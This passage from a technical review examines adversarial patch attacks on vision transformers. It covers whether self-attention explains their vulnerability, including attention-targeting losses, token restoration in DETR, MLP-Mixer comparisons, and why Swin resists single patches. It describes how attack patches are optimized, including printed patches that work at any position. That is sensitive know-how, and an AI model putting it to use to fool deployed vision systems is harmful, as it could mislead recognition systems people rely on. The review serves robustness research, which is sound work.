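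The method trains a small network of five convolutional layers to turn random noise into a patch. It pastes the patch at a random position on a training image, and the model under attack classifies the result. It then uses the gradient to update only the small network, so that the model gives more probability to a chosen wrong class. Because the position keeps varying, the patch has to work at many of the 256 possible offsets from a grid of 16×16-pixel tokens.

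The table shows how often each model predicted the chosen class, in percent:

| Side of the patch | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 59.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 64 pixels | 96.8 | 69.6 | 64.3 |
| 80 pixels | 99.6 | 97.1 | 88.7 |

A patch that can be placed anywhere seems to need to be much larger. The three sizes cover 4.6%, 8.2% and 12.8% of the image, compared with 0.51% for one token. But the task was also harder because the patch had to work on many images and produce a particular wrong class, so misalignment alone doesn't explain the extra area.

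The results show that a pattern can remain effective when the grid cuts it at different places, if the attacker prepares it for that. The earlier patches were therefore fragile to one-pixel shifts partly because they were optimized for a single position. The results don't show that partial control of tokens is enough, because on the two ViT models the patches also contain at least 4, 9 and 16 whole tokens wherever they lie.

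Shao didn't test the same method with aligned patches only, so we don't know how much less effective a patch becomes when it's made position-independent. Shao also didn't test a ResNet or try optimizing a patch directly over random positions, without the small network. Such a patch might have worked just as well.

The finished patches tolerated other changes. On ViT-B/16, an 80×80 patch kept more than 80% of its success rate when Shao halved its range of brightness. Shifting its colours lowered the success rate only from 91.6% to 90.9% or 90.7%. Shao also printed patches on ordinary paper and photographed them beside objects with a phone. The attack reportedly worked indoors and outdoors, at an angle and with the paper bent, but the study gives only example photographs and no success rate.

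## Is self-attention the cause?

Self-attention is probably partly why one adversarial patch does so much damage to a vision transformer, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason. An attacker can make one token dominate an attention layer, and some attacks are stronger when designed to do this. However, attacks not designed to do this already cause most of the damage to most of the transformers tested, and the accuracy of a network with tokens but no attention also collapses when an attacker faintly changes five tokens.

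### How one token could dominate the others

Gu et al. and Lovisotto et al. describe much the same process. The patch changes the attacked token's vector and therefore its key. If the new key points the same way as the other tokens' queries, its scores with them rise. The softmax turns higher scores into larger attention weights, so the other tokens take in more of the attacked token's content and less of everything else. The patch has captured the layer's attention when most tokens give most of their weight to the attacked one.

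A small example shows how large the change in score has to be. Leave out the class token, so that there are 196 tokens, and suppose that 195 of them have the same score. If the attacked token's score is s higher, its attention weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+195}$$

A token needs a score lead of only 5.3 to get half of the total weight. The last column of the table gives the weight after dividing every score by two, the kind of defence Gu and colleagues proposed.

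| Lead in score, s | Attention weight | Weight with scores halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 7.5 | 90.3% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.1% |

Let v_a be the attacked token's value and v̄ the average value of the other 195. Each token then receives the update w·v_a + (1 − w)·v̄. With a lead of 10, the 195 unaltered tokens together supply less than 1% of that update.

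A standard vision transformer adds the attention update to a token's existing vector. Capturing one layer adds the attacker's content and displaces what the token would otherwise have received in that layer, but it does not erase what the token already held. The attacker may need to capture several layers before the patch dominates.

One key also has to raise its scores with many queries at once. If the attacker shifts the key by Δ, the average change in score over n queries is

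$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_i\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt d}=\frac{\bar q\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt d}$$

where q̄ is the mean query. If the queries all point roughly the same way, a shift along q̄ raises nearly every score. If they point in all directions, q̄ is close to zero, and any shift that raises some scores lowers others by about as much.

A patch can also do harm without capturing attention, because it changes the attacked token's value as well as its key. The other tokens then receive different content even if every attention weight stays the same. Since tokens exchange information only in the attention layers, any successful patch must act through attention in some sense. The dispute is over whether it works mainly by changing the weights or the content.

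The attention weights may be the cause. Layer normalization comes before attention, so the attacker can't make a token's value arbitrarily large. At a weight of 0.5%, a value of limited size can't do much harm in one layer, though small effects could build up over many layers.

### Evidence from attention maps and gradients

Gu and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers into one map. On a clean photograph of a dog, DeiT's map highlights the head. When an adversarial patch is added, the highlight shifts towards it. Rollout doesn't work on a ResNet, so they also mapped the gradient of the predicted class with respect to the pixels, which they could compute for both kinds of model.

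They then measured what share of the total gradient lay inside the patch, and how often the patch contained the largest gradient in the image. The table below gives both as percentages for aligned 16×16 patches, using the gradient towards the correct class. The last row gives the values expected if the patch were no different from any other square.

| Model | Share of gradient inside the patch | Patch contains the largest gradient |
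|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1.98 | 8.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04 | 3.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| No difference | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On DeiT-small, the patch has about four times its proportional share of the gradient, while on ResNet-50 it has slightly less than its share. This supports the claim that the patch attracts attention on a transformer. But 98% of DeiT-small's gradient lies outside the patch, and the largest value is also outside it in more than nine cases out of ten. Gu and colleagues write that DeiT's main attention remains on the object in these maps. They derive their defence, however, by assuming that the attacked token's weight is close to one and all other weights are close to zero. The gradient maps provide no evidence that the patch captures attention this completely.

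Gradients can't rule it out either. A softmax weight already close to one hardly changes when the scores change slightly, so a fully captured layer might have only small gradients at the patch. The gradient share also doesn't track vulnerability within the DeiT family. It is half as large on DeiT-tiny as on DeiT-small, although the patches fool DeiT-tiny slightly more often.

A more basic problem is that the maps show attention moving when the model fails, which doesn't prove that the movement caused the failure. When Fu and colleagues changed the whole image by less than one grey level, DeiT-small's accuracy fell to 11.40%, but in the maps they published, attention hardly differed from that on the clean image. Their token-sized patches, by contrast, changed the maps considerably.

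The attention explanation is attractive partly because it could also explain why transformers do better under natural corruption. In Gu and colleagues' rollout maps, DeiT gives less weight to naturally corrupted tokens that cover the main object, while a ResNet's feature maps look almost unchanged. If attention weights depend on content, the network can lower them for corrupted tokens and an attacker can raise them for a patch. The evidence that the network lowers them is only visual, because Gu and colleagues found the gradients too noisy to compare transformers and ResNets under natural corruption.

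Attention doesn't always help with natural damage, though. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, 2023) examined self-attention to explain why transformers still lose accuracy under common corruptions, and described a problem called "token overfocusing". Changing the attention mechanism improved accuracy on corrupted images by 2.4 percentage points over an already robust transformer.

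The effect of patch position is also consistent with attention being the cause. On ResNet-18, patches near the centre fool the network most often, even when Gu and colleagues use only photographs whose main object is in a corner. On DeiT-tiny, the fooling rate is similar wherever the patch is placed, even when the main object is in the centre. Lovisotto and colleagues found the same contrast when they moved a patch from the corner to the centre. ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, but ViT-Base's fell only from 3.1% to 2.4%. An attention layer connects every token directly to every other, which would explain why position matters so little in the transformers. However, any network that mixes all positions at once should behave similarly, even without attention.

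### Flattening the attention weights

Changing attention and measuring the effect is better evidence than looking at a map. Gu and colleagues did this with "smoothed attention", which divides every score Z by a temperature T greater than one before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m\exp(Z_{im}/T)}$$

A higher temperature makes the attention weights more even. Raising the temperature reportedly made transformers more robust to adversarial patches at several settings and rarely lowered clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT, which combines attention with convolution, but hardly changed the robustness of Swin, which limits attention to small windows.

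They justify the method with an inequality, according to which a token's vector deviates less from its clean value when the attention is smoothed. They state this inequality without proving it. It does hold in the simple example above. If clean attention is even and the tokens' content stays fixed, the attack moves the update by

$$\left(w-\tfrac{1}{196}\right)(v_a-\bar v)$$

With a lead of 10, a temperature of 2 reduces w from 99.1% to 43.2%, so the update moves less than half as far.

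But the inequality doesn't always hold. If a patch leaves all attention weights unchanged, the original model's deviation is zero by Gu and colleagues' definition, while the smoothed model has different weights and usually a deviation above zero. Their definition also applies both sets of weights to the same vectors, so it leaves out any harm from the change in the attacked token's content. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that capture causes the damage, and can't be evidence for it.

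Gu and colleagues also don't say whether they optimized new patches against the smoothed model, and they don't describe any attack adapted to it. If they reused patches made for the original model, the improvement would mean little, because in their own tests a finished 16×16 patch made for one network fooled another at most 2.2% of the time.

An attacker who knows that T = 2 could try to double the lead from 10 to 20, which would restore the attention weight to 99.1%. Smoothing also makes small attention weights about half as sensitive to changes in score, so a standard attack may need more steps. The result suggests that attention weights matter, but measuring how much would require a longer attack optimized on the smoothed model.

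### When a single key can capture a layer

Lovisotto and colleagues studied capture in an artificial attention layer, where they could vary one property at a time. The entries of each token's vector are random numbers with mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplies the vector by −c and the key matrix multiplies it by c, so queries and keys point in opposite directions unless μ is zero. The attacker can change each entry of one token by at most ε, and succeeds when that token gets an attention weight of at least 0.99 from at least 95% of the queries.

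They found that the attacker needs a smaller change when c is larger, when the vectors have more entries, and when μ is further from zero. The reason is visible in the formula for the score. When μ is positive, the attacker lowers every entry of the attacked token by ε, and its score with query j rises by

$$c^2\varepsilon\left(\mu\sqrt d+z_j\right)$$

where d is the number of entries and z_j is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. With c = 1, d = 64 and μ = 1, the average gain is 8ε, and about 95% of the queries gain at least 6.4ε. With μ = 0, the average gain is zero and the scores fall for half of the queries.

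Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. Their vectors have many entries, and the learned shifts in their normalization layers usually move the average away from zero. Lovisotto and colleagues estimated the equivalent of c by computing the largest singular value of the product of each layer's query and key matrices, which is the greatest factor by which that product can stretch a vector. In the first layer of ViT-Base, training raised this value from 0.80 to 60.96. In DeiT-Base, it reached 175.28.

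These values explain why capture is possible, but they don't predict which model is easier to fool. DeiT-Base has larger values than ViT-Base in all six layers the researchers list, yet it was more robust to their attacks. The raw values may not be comparable, because the learned scale of the normalization layers also affects the scores.

The researchers then asked whether ordinary attacks make use of this weakness. Leaving out the value matrix, an attention layer computes the product of its weights A and the token vectors X. By the product rule, the gradient has two parts:

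$$\nabla(AX)=(\nabla A)\,X+A\,\nabla X$$

The first part measures the effect of changing the weights, and the second measures the effect of changing the content while the weights stay fixed. In most of the early layers, the weights part was typically about 20 times smaller than the content part, so an attacker who follows the gradient would work mainly on the content. The difference was smaller in the last layers. In the twelfth, the weights part was about a quarter the size of the content part for ViT-Base and about a tenth for DeiT-Base.

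Gu and colleagues used an ordinary gradient attack and attributed its success to captured attention, but Lovisotto and colleagues argue that such attacks are biased towards ignoring the attention weights. Both could be partly right, because small effects on the weights may accumulate over 10,000 steps, and changed content in one layer alters the queries and keys in the next. But if ordinary attacks work mainly by changing content, their success against transformers is poor evidence that the patches capture attention.

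### Attacks that aim at attention

Lovisotto and colleagues designed Attention-Fool to exploit the neglected route by adding a second goal to the usual loss. The attack first rescales queries and keys to an average length of one so that heads are comparable. For each head in each layer, it then averages the attacked key's scores with all the queries, before the softmax. It combines these averages with a smooth version of the maximum, which lets it concentrate on the most vulnerable heads. Another version counts only the query of the class token, the token from which the model computes its answer.

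They tested the attack in the same way as in their patch-size experiment, with a full 16×16 patch and 250 steps. They also tried momentum, a standard technique that moves the patch along a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one alone. The robust accuracies, in percent, for the class-token version were:

| Model | Ordinary attack | With attention loss | With momentum | With both |
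|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-Base, 384×384 images | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-tiny | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-Base | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-Base, 384×384 images | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |

The attention loss clearly helps against the two ViT models. On the larger images, it removes another 11 points even with momentum added. So ordinary attacks miss some patches that work by drawing attention.

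On the DeiT models, momentum helps the attacker far more than the attention loss does. On DeiT-Base, momentum lowers robust accuracy by 19 points, compared with 2 points for the attention loss. Adding the attention loss to momentum lowers robust accuracy by another 4 points if the loss targets the class token, but raises it from 16.8% to 19.3% if the loss targets all queries. If neglected attention weights were DeiT-Base's main protection against ordinary attacks, the attention loss should help most on that model, because the weights part of its final-layer gradient is especially small, but it helps very little.

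An ordinary attack with momentum, which isn't specific to attention, leaves ViT-Base with 3.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 49.0%. The attention loss can widen that 46-point gap by at most 3.1 points. Croce and Hein also reduced DeiT-small's accuracy to 0% without an attention loss. Some of those ordinary patches may still have captured attention, but the attacker didn't need to optimize for that.

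Targeting a single layer gave uneven results. On ViT-Base, applying the attention loss to the first layer alone brought accuracy to 0.0%, but applying it to the second layer alone left accuracy at 39.1%, compared with 3.1% for an attack that used momentum but no attention loss. On DeiT-Base, applying the loss to any single layer made the attack weaker than omitting it. Lovisotto and colleagues also note that some patches fooled the model with only minor changes to the last layer's attention map.

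Drawing attention may not be enough to change the predicted class, either. When the researchers did not rescale queries and keys, ViT-Base kept about 80% accuracy under attack, close to its clean accuracy of 85.0%. They think that scores from different heads were no longer comparable, so the attack probably focused on the wrong heads. The attention loss also did little to help targeted attacks, in which the model had to predict one particular wrong class. It raised the success rate on ViT-Base from 42.7% to 43.6% with momentum, but lowered it from 30.0% to 19.5% without momentum. The researchers suggest that the two losses may need a different balance in targeted attacks.

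*Patch-Fool* uses attention twice. Fu and colleagues first choose the token that has the largest total attention weight in the fifth layer, summed over all heads and queries on the clean image. They then add a loss that rewards larger attention weights for that token. Because this loss can work against the classification loss, they adjust its gradient g_att whenever it points partly against the classification gradient g_cls:

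$$g_{\text{att}}\leftarrow g_{\text{att}}-\frac{g_{\text{att}}\cdot g_{\text{cls}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cls}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{cls}}$$

This removes only the part that conflicts.

Choosing the token by attention helped the attacker slightly. DeiT-Base's robust accuracy was 24.76% when the token was chosen at random, 24.67% when it was chosen by gradient and 22.12% when it was chosen by attention. On DeiT-small, choosing by gradient was worse for the attacker than choosing at random, leaving robust accuracy at 11.70% compared with 7.41%. The New York University studies selected tokens by gradient, so they may have understated how vulnerable some transformers are.

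The attention loss then lowered DeiT-Base's accuracy under attack from 22.12% to 18.95%, or about 79 more misclassified images out of 2,500. Some of this drop could be variation between runs, since another table lists 21.03% for what appears to be the same attack without the extra loss. Adding the two losses without adjusting the gradients made the attack much weaker, leaving the model's accuracy at 63.46%.

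Lovisotto and colleagues found the *Patch-Fool* loss weaker than an ordinary attack with momentum: DeiT-Base kept 52.9% accuracy under the first and 16.8% under the second. They attribute this to the loss acting on the attention weights after the softmax, where gradients can be tiny, instead of on the scores before it. But they had replaced the optimizer and used a fixed corner token, so they tested only the loss, not the complete Patch-Fool attack.

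### Restoring one token in an object detector

The most direct evidence for capture comes from DETR, an object detector that runs a ResNet on an image and then feeds each position in the resulting feature map to a transformer as a token. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64 patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and tried to make DETR miss objects elsewhere. They optimized one kind of patch with the ordinary loss and another only to raise the scores of a single token in the first attention layer, with no term for the detector's output.

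To check whether that token was responsible, they replaced it with the corresponding token from the clean image and reran the rest of the network. The table gives mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, on 100 images. "Finer grid" means a feature map with twice the resolution.

| DETR version | No attack | Ordinary patch | Ordinary patch, token restored | Attention-only patch | Attention-only patch, token restored |
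|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 39.0 | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 2.1 | 50.7 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 10.2 | 57.1 |

An attack that only draws attention to one token can disable the ResNet-101 version almost completely, and restoring that token repairs nearly all the damage, so attention capture is a weakness in this network. But the same repair barely helps against ordinary patches, which must work some other way.

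The ordinary patches may still rely on attention. DETR's ResNet spreads a patch over several neighbouring tokens, so an ordinary patch could capture attention through a token that the researchers didn't restore. They also say they restored a key, but they computed it by running the clean image through the ResNet, which suggests that they replaced the whole token. If so, the test restored the token's content along with its key and can't separate their effects. Missing an object also counts as failure here, so a patch may succeed just by crowding out the rest of the image, whereas a patch that attacks a classifier has to make it output a wrong class.

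A cleaner test would be to record an ordinary vision transformer's attention weights on a clean image, then run the model on the same image with an aligned patch while holding those weights fixed. If the model recovered, the changed weights would be responsible for the failure, whereas if it still failed, changed content would be enough to cause it. The reverse test would combine attention weights from the attacked image with content from the clean one. As of December 2026, neither test seems to have been published for token-sized patches.

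### Keeping the tokens but removing attention

MLP-Mixer, which uses tokens but no attention, offers another way to separate the two. It mixes its tokens with learned weights that are the same for every image. In simplified form, a token's update is

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where the matrix M stays fixed after training. (The real network uses two such matrices with a nonlinear function between them.) An attacker who controls token j can change x_j but not M_ij, so capture in the sense above is impossible.

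Gu and colleagues found a fooling rate of 31.36% for Mixer-base with one aligned patch, close to ResNet-50's 30.6% and about half of DeiT-small's 61.5%. They concluded that attention, not the division into tokens, makes transformers vulnerable. Mixer-base is considerably larger than DeiT-small, so the comparison doesn't control for size, but it is still the best evidence for blaming attention in a plain image classifier.

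The 2021 study by Joshi and colleagues supports this less clearly for attacks on one token. Mixer's robust accuracy was 26.91%, about 10 points above DeiT's and level with the Wide ResNet's, but far below ResNet-101's 49.50%.

With five faintly changed tokens, the result is the opposite. MLP-Mixer kept 5.98%, close to DeiT's 6.31%, while ResNet-50 kept 31.22%. The gap between MLP-Mixer and ResNet-50 is about 76 images out of 300, too large to be chance. A network without attention can therefore be as fragile as a transformer when several tokens change slightly.

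The study's results for an attacker who can rewrite five tokens freely can't help decide between the explanations, because two appendix tables give different figures for Mixer, 0.0% and 5.31%. At 0.0%, Mixer would match the transformers, but at 5.31% its robustness would fall between that of ResNet-50, which kept 0.33%, and ResNet-101, which kept 8.64%.

These results may point to two weaknesses. Attention could explain why a single fully rewritten token does so much harm, while direct mixing of all tokens, which Mixer and transformers share, could explain why damage from several tokens adds up so quickly. This would also fit the token-budget experiments, in which each additional token broke a growing share of the remaining images on transformers. But this explanation relies on one Mixer result from each of two studies, which used different attacks. A direct test would be to attack one to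 five tokens in a Mixer and a transformer of the same size, trained the same way.

### Changing the attention formula

Researchers still use the attention explanation. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a proposed defence, describes adversarial patches as hijacking attention in vision transformers, but it presents this as background and does not test it separately. Two studies from 2025 provide new evidence about attention, though neither compares transformers with convolutional networks under aligned patches.

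*PatchGuard* (2025) argues that a network is easier to attack when each token attends to only a few others. To test this, the researchers sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely ViT-Base spread its attention in the last layer. Attacks succeeded less often in groups with more widely spread attention, both in a normally trained model and in an adversarially trained one. This is what the capture explanation would predict, but it is only a correlation across images. Scans with widely spread attention may be easier to classify for other reasons.

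Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, examined a modified formula. Differential attention computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts part of one from the other:

$$\text{output}=(A_1-\lambda A_2)V$$

The aim is to cancel weight that both sets give to irrelevant tokens. It might seem that this would protect against patches as well, but the subtraction can also amplify an attack. Let ρ be the size of A₂'s gradient relative to A₁'s, and θ the angle between the two gradients. The gradient of the difference is then larger than A₁'s own by a factor of

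$$\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\rho^2-2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}$$

With the usual starting value of λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal size, the factor is 0.2 if the gradients point the same way and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues found that the gradients often pointed in opposite directions, especially in small one-layer networks.

They then placed unrestricted patches at random positions. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64×64-pixel photographs, they compared two four-layer transformers that differed in their attention formula. The success rates, in percent, were:

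| Side of the patch | Standard attention | Differential attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| 4 pixels | 40.7 | 45.6 |
| 8 pixels | 61.4 | 64.7 |

Differential attention was 3 to 5 points more vulnerable at every size. In CLIP models, it was also more vulnerable on one collection of photographs, but on ImageNet the two kinds of attention performed almost equally under patch attacks.

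Changing the attention formula while keeping the same tokens can thus change how well patches work. The effect is small next to the 31-point gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50, but differential attention isn't designed to prevent a patch from capturing attention. A patch could still get a large weight in A₁ and a small one in A₂.

The gradient formula also doesn't fully explain the results. If the two gradients oppose each other, a larger λ should make the network steadily more sensitive. In a test with faint changes to whole images, the success rate rose from 40.7% when λ started at 0.5 to 85.0% at 0.8, but then fell to 41.6% at 0.95. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction reduces the vulnerability. They measured how sensitive the attention layers were to small changes, but not how much attention the patches drew, so the higher success rates may have little to do with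 capture.

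## Do smaller or less separate tokens protect a transformer?

Nobody has shown that smaller tokens alone protect a transformer. Swin, which starts from tokens of 4×4 pixels and merges them in stages, resists a single adversarial patch about as well as a convolutional network. Its tokens don't overlap, just like those of a standard vision transformer, and the experiment cited as evidence that overlap helps most likely varied something else.

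Swin's robustness is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the attention explanation, because Swin uses self-attention throughout. Joshi and colleagues argue instead that a network is fragile if it depends heavily on separate tokens that an attacker can replace whole. They attribute Swin's robustness to overlapping tokens and BEiT's to masked pre-training. Gu and colleagues think Swin's attention is hard for one patch to manipulate because it works within small regions whose borders move between layers.

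### How Swin cuts up an image

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, cut the image into non-overlapping squares of 4×4 pixels, so each token starts from 48 colour values. The network has four stages. Between stages, it joins each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens by putting their four vectors in a row and multiplying them by a learned matrix. Each attention layer works inside windows of 7×7 tokens. For a 224×224 image, this gives:

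| Stage | Area per token | Tokens | Area per window | Covered by an aligned 16×16 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4×4 | 3,136 | 28×28 | 16 whole tokens |
| 2 | 8×8 | 784 | 56×56 | 4 whole tokens |
| 3 | 16×16 | 196 | 112×112 | 1 whole token |
| 4 | 32×32 | 49 | 224×224 | a quarter of one token |

Joshi and colleagues use 16×16 as the token size for all their models, but on Swin a square of that size covers 16 of the original tokens. The square does match a merged token in stage 3, which contains 18 of Swin-Base's 24 attention layers. By then, earlier layers have mixed in information from the clean pixels around the patch, so the attacker no longer supplies everything in that token.

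In every second layer, Swin moves the window borders by three token positions along each axis, so tokens on opposite sides of an old border can exchange information. The tokens stay where they are, and merging doesn't make them overlap, because each token joins exactly one group.

Small windows limit how far a patch's influence spreads in one layer, but they also increase the patch's share of the tokens in its window. An aligned patch inside one first-stage window makes up 16 of the window's 49 tokens. With equal attention weights, it would supply 33% of the update to each token in the window, compared with 0.5% in a standard vision transformer. Its influence in that layer would stay within the window, which covers 1.6% of the image. In stage 4, one window spans the whole image, so local attention delays the spread of the patch's influence but does not prevent it. The explanation from Gu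 and colleagues is therefore plausible but incomplete.

### How much better Swin does

In the New York University follow-up, all three Swin models beat every other model at budgets of two and five squares. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | No attack | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 82.90 | 69.11 | 58.36 | 30.73 | 5.42 |
| Swin-Base | 85.11 | 73.11 | 62.33 | 34.48 | 7.81 |
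| Swin-Large | 86.24 | 73.43 | 61.52 | 27.07 | 3.04 |
| DeiT3-Base | 83.61 | 44.87 | 11.88 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 86.72 | 64.47 | 47.81 | 20.10 | 6.54 |

Swin-Base leads DeiT3-Base by 28 points with one square and by 34 with five. On Swin-Base, the share of surviving images that each added square breaks rises slowly, from 14% for the first square to an average of 18% for the third to fifth.

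The same study includes an attack that rewrites five 4×4 squares, each a complete first-stage token in Swin. Swin-Base's accuracy falls to 77.85%, a loss of 9% of its correct answers. DeiT3-Base loses 22% to the same squares, even though they don't fill any of its tokens. Matching the token size is evidently not enough to do much damage when each token covers only 16 pixels.

These were ready-made models, so differences in training could explain some of Swin's lead. They probably don't explain all of it, because Gu and colleagues trained their own Swin models using the setup from their matched pairs and found them as robust as convolutional networks.

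Later work confirms the lead but also suggests that the follow-up's attack was too weak to measure Swin's robustness well. Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, ran Patch-Fool for 250 steps on 2,500 ImageNet images, choosing the squares at random. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | No attack | 1 square | 2 squares | 4 squares |
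|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 81.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-Base | 81.9 | 25.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Swin-tiny | 81.5 | 40.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| Swin-Base | 84.5 | 43.7 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| VMamba-tiny | 83.1 | 50.7 | 24.8 | 11.5 |
| VMamba-Base | 83.7 | 59.7 | 30.8 | 10.2 |

Against one square, Swin-tiny scores 34 points higher than DeiT-small, which is about the same size. But Swin-Base scores only 43.7% here, compared with 73.11% in the follow-up, even though this attacker didn't choose the most promising square. Against four squares, Swin-Base is nearly as vulnerable as DeiT-Base.

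The study did not test a ResNet, but its scores for the two DeiT models are within a point of those Fu and colleagues found with randomly chosen squares, so a rough comparison between the two studies seems fair. ResNet-50 scored 31.57% in that earlier test, about 9 points below Swin-tiny's score in this study.

VMamba is a state space model, a kind of network that scans the image along rows and columns and carries a running summary forward instead of using attention. Du and colleagues describe its staged structure as much like Swin's, and it beats Swin at every size they tested. This suggests that building up an image in stages helps with or without attention. They also report that the attack has trouble estimating the gradient of one of VMamba's parameters. Some attacks may have failed for that reason, so the size of VMamba's lead is less certain.

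### Attacks that work better on Swin

Swin is not more robust than other transformers in general. When Fu and colleagues attacked whole images with changes of about a quarter of a grey level, Swin-tiny kept 38.80% accuracy, compared with 53.70% for DeiT-small and 35.00% for ResNet-50. They concluded that attention across the whole image protects against this kind of attack better than local attention does. If so, the design that helps Swin against one concentrated patch may hurt it against faint changes across the whole image.

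Swin also did worse against the patches that Shao trained to work anywhere on any image. At 48×48 pixels, such a patch succeeded about nine times as often on Swin-B as on ViT-B/16. Shao relates this to an earlier finding that transformers lose robustness when their design emphasizes low-level features, such as edges and textures.

A simpler reason may be the token grid. A patch placed at random can fall at 256 different offsets from a grid of 16-pixel tokens, but only 16 from a grid of 4-pixel tokens like Swin's. Swin's first layer therefore divides a pattern in far fewer ways, which matters if the pattern has to work at any position. This can't be the full explanation, because later stages and windows repeat at longer intervals, and nobody seems to have tested it. Whatever the reason, a designer who chose Swin because it resists patches made for one image could end up with a model that is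 easier to fool with a printed patch.

### What the shift experiment varied

To test their explanation, Joshi and colleagues trained four Swin models with different "shifts" and attacked them with squares of four sizes. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Size of each square | Shift 0 | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.04 | 82.01 | 82.02 | 81.94 |
| 1×1 | 78.56 | 79.75 | 80.18 | 79.89 |
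| 4×4 | 71.62 | 73.82 | 75.20 | 74.37 |
| 8×8 | 60.31 | 64.00 | 66.80 | 64.55 |
| 16×16 | 33.52 | 36.18 | 42.49 | 38.07 |

In the table, robustness peaks at a shift of 2 and then falls at every patch size, although they conclude that it rises with the shift. They also conclude that the step from 0 to 1 matters most. That step is the largest for the three smaller patch sizes, but for 16×16 squares it adds only 2.7 points, while the step from 1 to 2 adds 6.3.

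The meaning of "shift" is a bigger problem. Joshi and colleagues define it as the number of pixels by which consecutive tokens overlap, but they say they varied it in the module that computes attention in shifted windows. In Liu and colleagues' design, that module moves windows, not tokens. Liu and colleagues describe the displacement in "pixels" but mean positions in the grid of tokens, which may have caused the confusion. Their standard displacement is three positions, and the experiment's range also ends at three. All four models therefore probably had the same non-overlapping tokens and differed in how well information passed between neighbouring windows.

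Read this way, the result gives some support to Gu and colleagues, since moving the windows seems to help. It provides no evidence about overlapping tokens. It also leaves most of Swin's robustness unexplained. The model with no shift kept 33.52%, whereas every DeiT3 model fell below 1% against five squares. (Joshi and colleagues don't state the budget for this experiment, but the scores are close to those of the ready-made Swin against five squares and far from its 69.11% against one.)

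Even the benefit of shifting is uncertain. The study reports one model per setting, and training the same network twice can give different robustness. The three models with a shift have almost identical clean accuracy but differ by up to 6 points under attack. The ready-made Swin, presumably with the standard shift of 3, scored 30.73% under apparently the same attack, 7 points below the retrained model with that shift. The two may differ in size as well as training, but such a large gap makes it hard to trust a pattern based on four training runs.

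### Other ways to make tokens less separate

ConvNeXtV2 is another problem for the overlap explanation. Joshi and colleagues list it among the models that depend less on single tokens, but Croce and Hein point out that ConvNeXt, the design it extends, also begins by cutting the image into separate squares. ConvNeXtV2-Base still kept 64.47% against one 16×16 adversarial patch. A network can evidently start from separate squares and do well if it then combines them gradually with their neighbours. Swin, VMamba and ConvNeXt all do this, while DeiT lets every token influence every other from the first layer.

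Gradual mixing could also partly explain the MLP-Mixer results. Mixer has large separate tokens and mixes them all at once, and it collapsed when the attacker faintly changed five of them. But it held up much better when the attacker changed only one, so gradual mixing can't be the only thing that matters.

Models that add convolution to a standard transformer have given mixed results. In Gu and colleagues' tests, LeViT, which puts convolutional layers before its attention layers, was less robust than the convolutional networks but more robust than the other transformers. XCiT-small, which has convolutions inside each block, scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 (4.1% against 1.2%) when Croce and Hein tried both aligned and misaligned patches on each image, but it was still very vulnerable.

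The ConvViT models in the follow-up did worse than most plain transformers, and the best of the three kept only 0.21% against five squares. For these models, Joshi and colleagues cite the paper on CvT, a hybrid whose tokens overlap. If they attacked CvT, its poor scores would be evidence against their own explanation. But the names and clean accuracies look more like those of ConViT, a different hybrid that keeps separate 16×16 tokens and borrows from convolution only in how it initializes its attention layers. In that case, the scores show only that borrowing an idea from convolution doesn't guarantee robustness.

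### Transformers with 14-pixel tokens

DeiT3-Huge has tokens of 14×14 pixels, so the follow-up's 16×16 squares don't match its grid. Along one axis, a square that starts at pixel 16a contains a whole token only if some multiple of 14 satisfies

$$16a\le 14b\le 16a+2$$

where a and b are whole numbers. For a 224-pixel image, this holds for 4 of the 14 possible starting points (a = 0, 6, 7 and 13). Only 4×4 = 16 of the 196 squares therefore contain a complete token.

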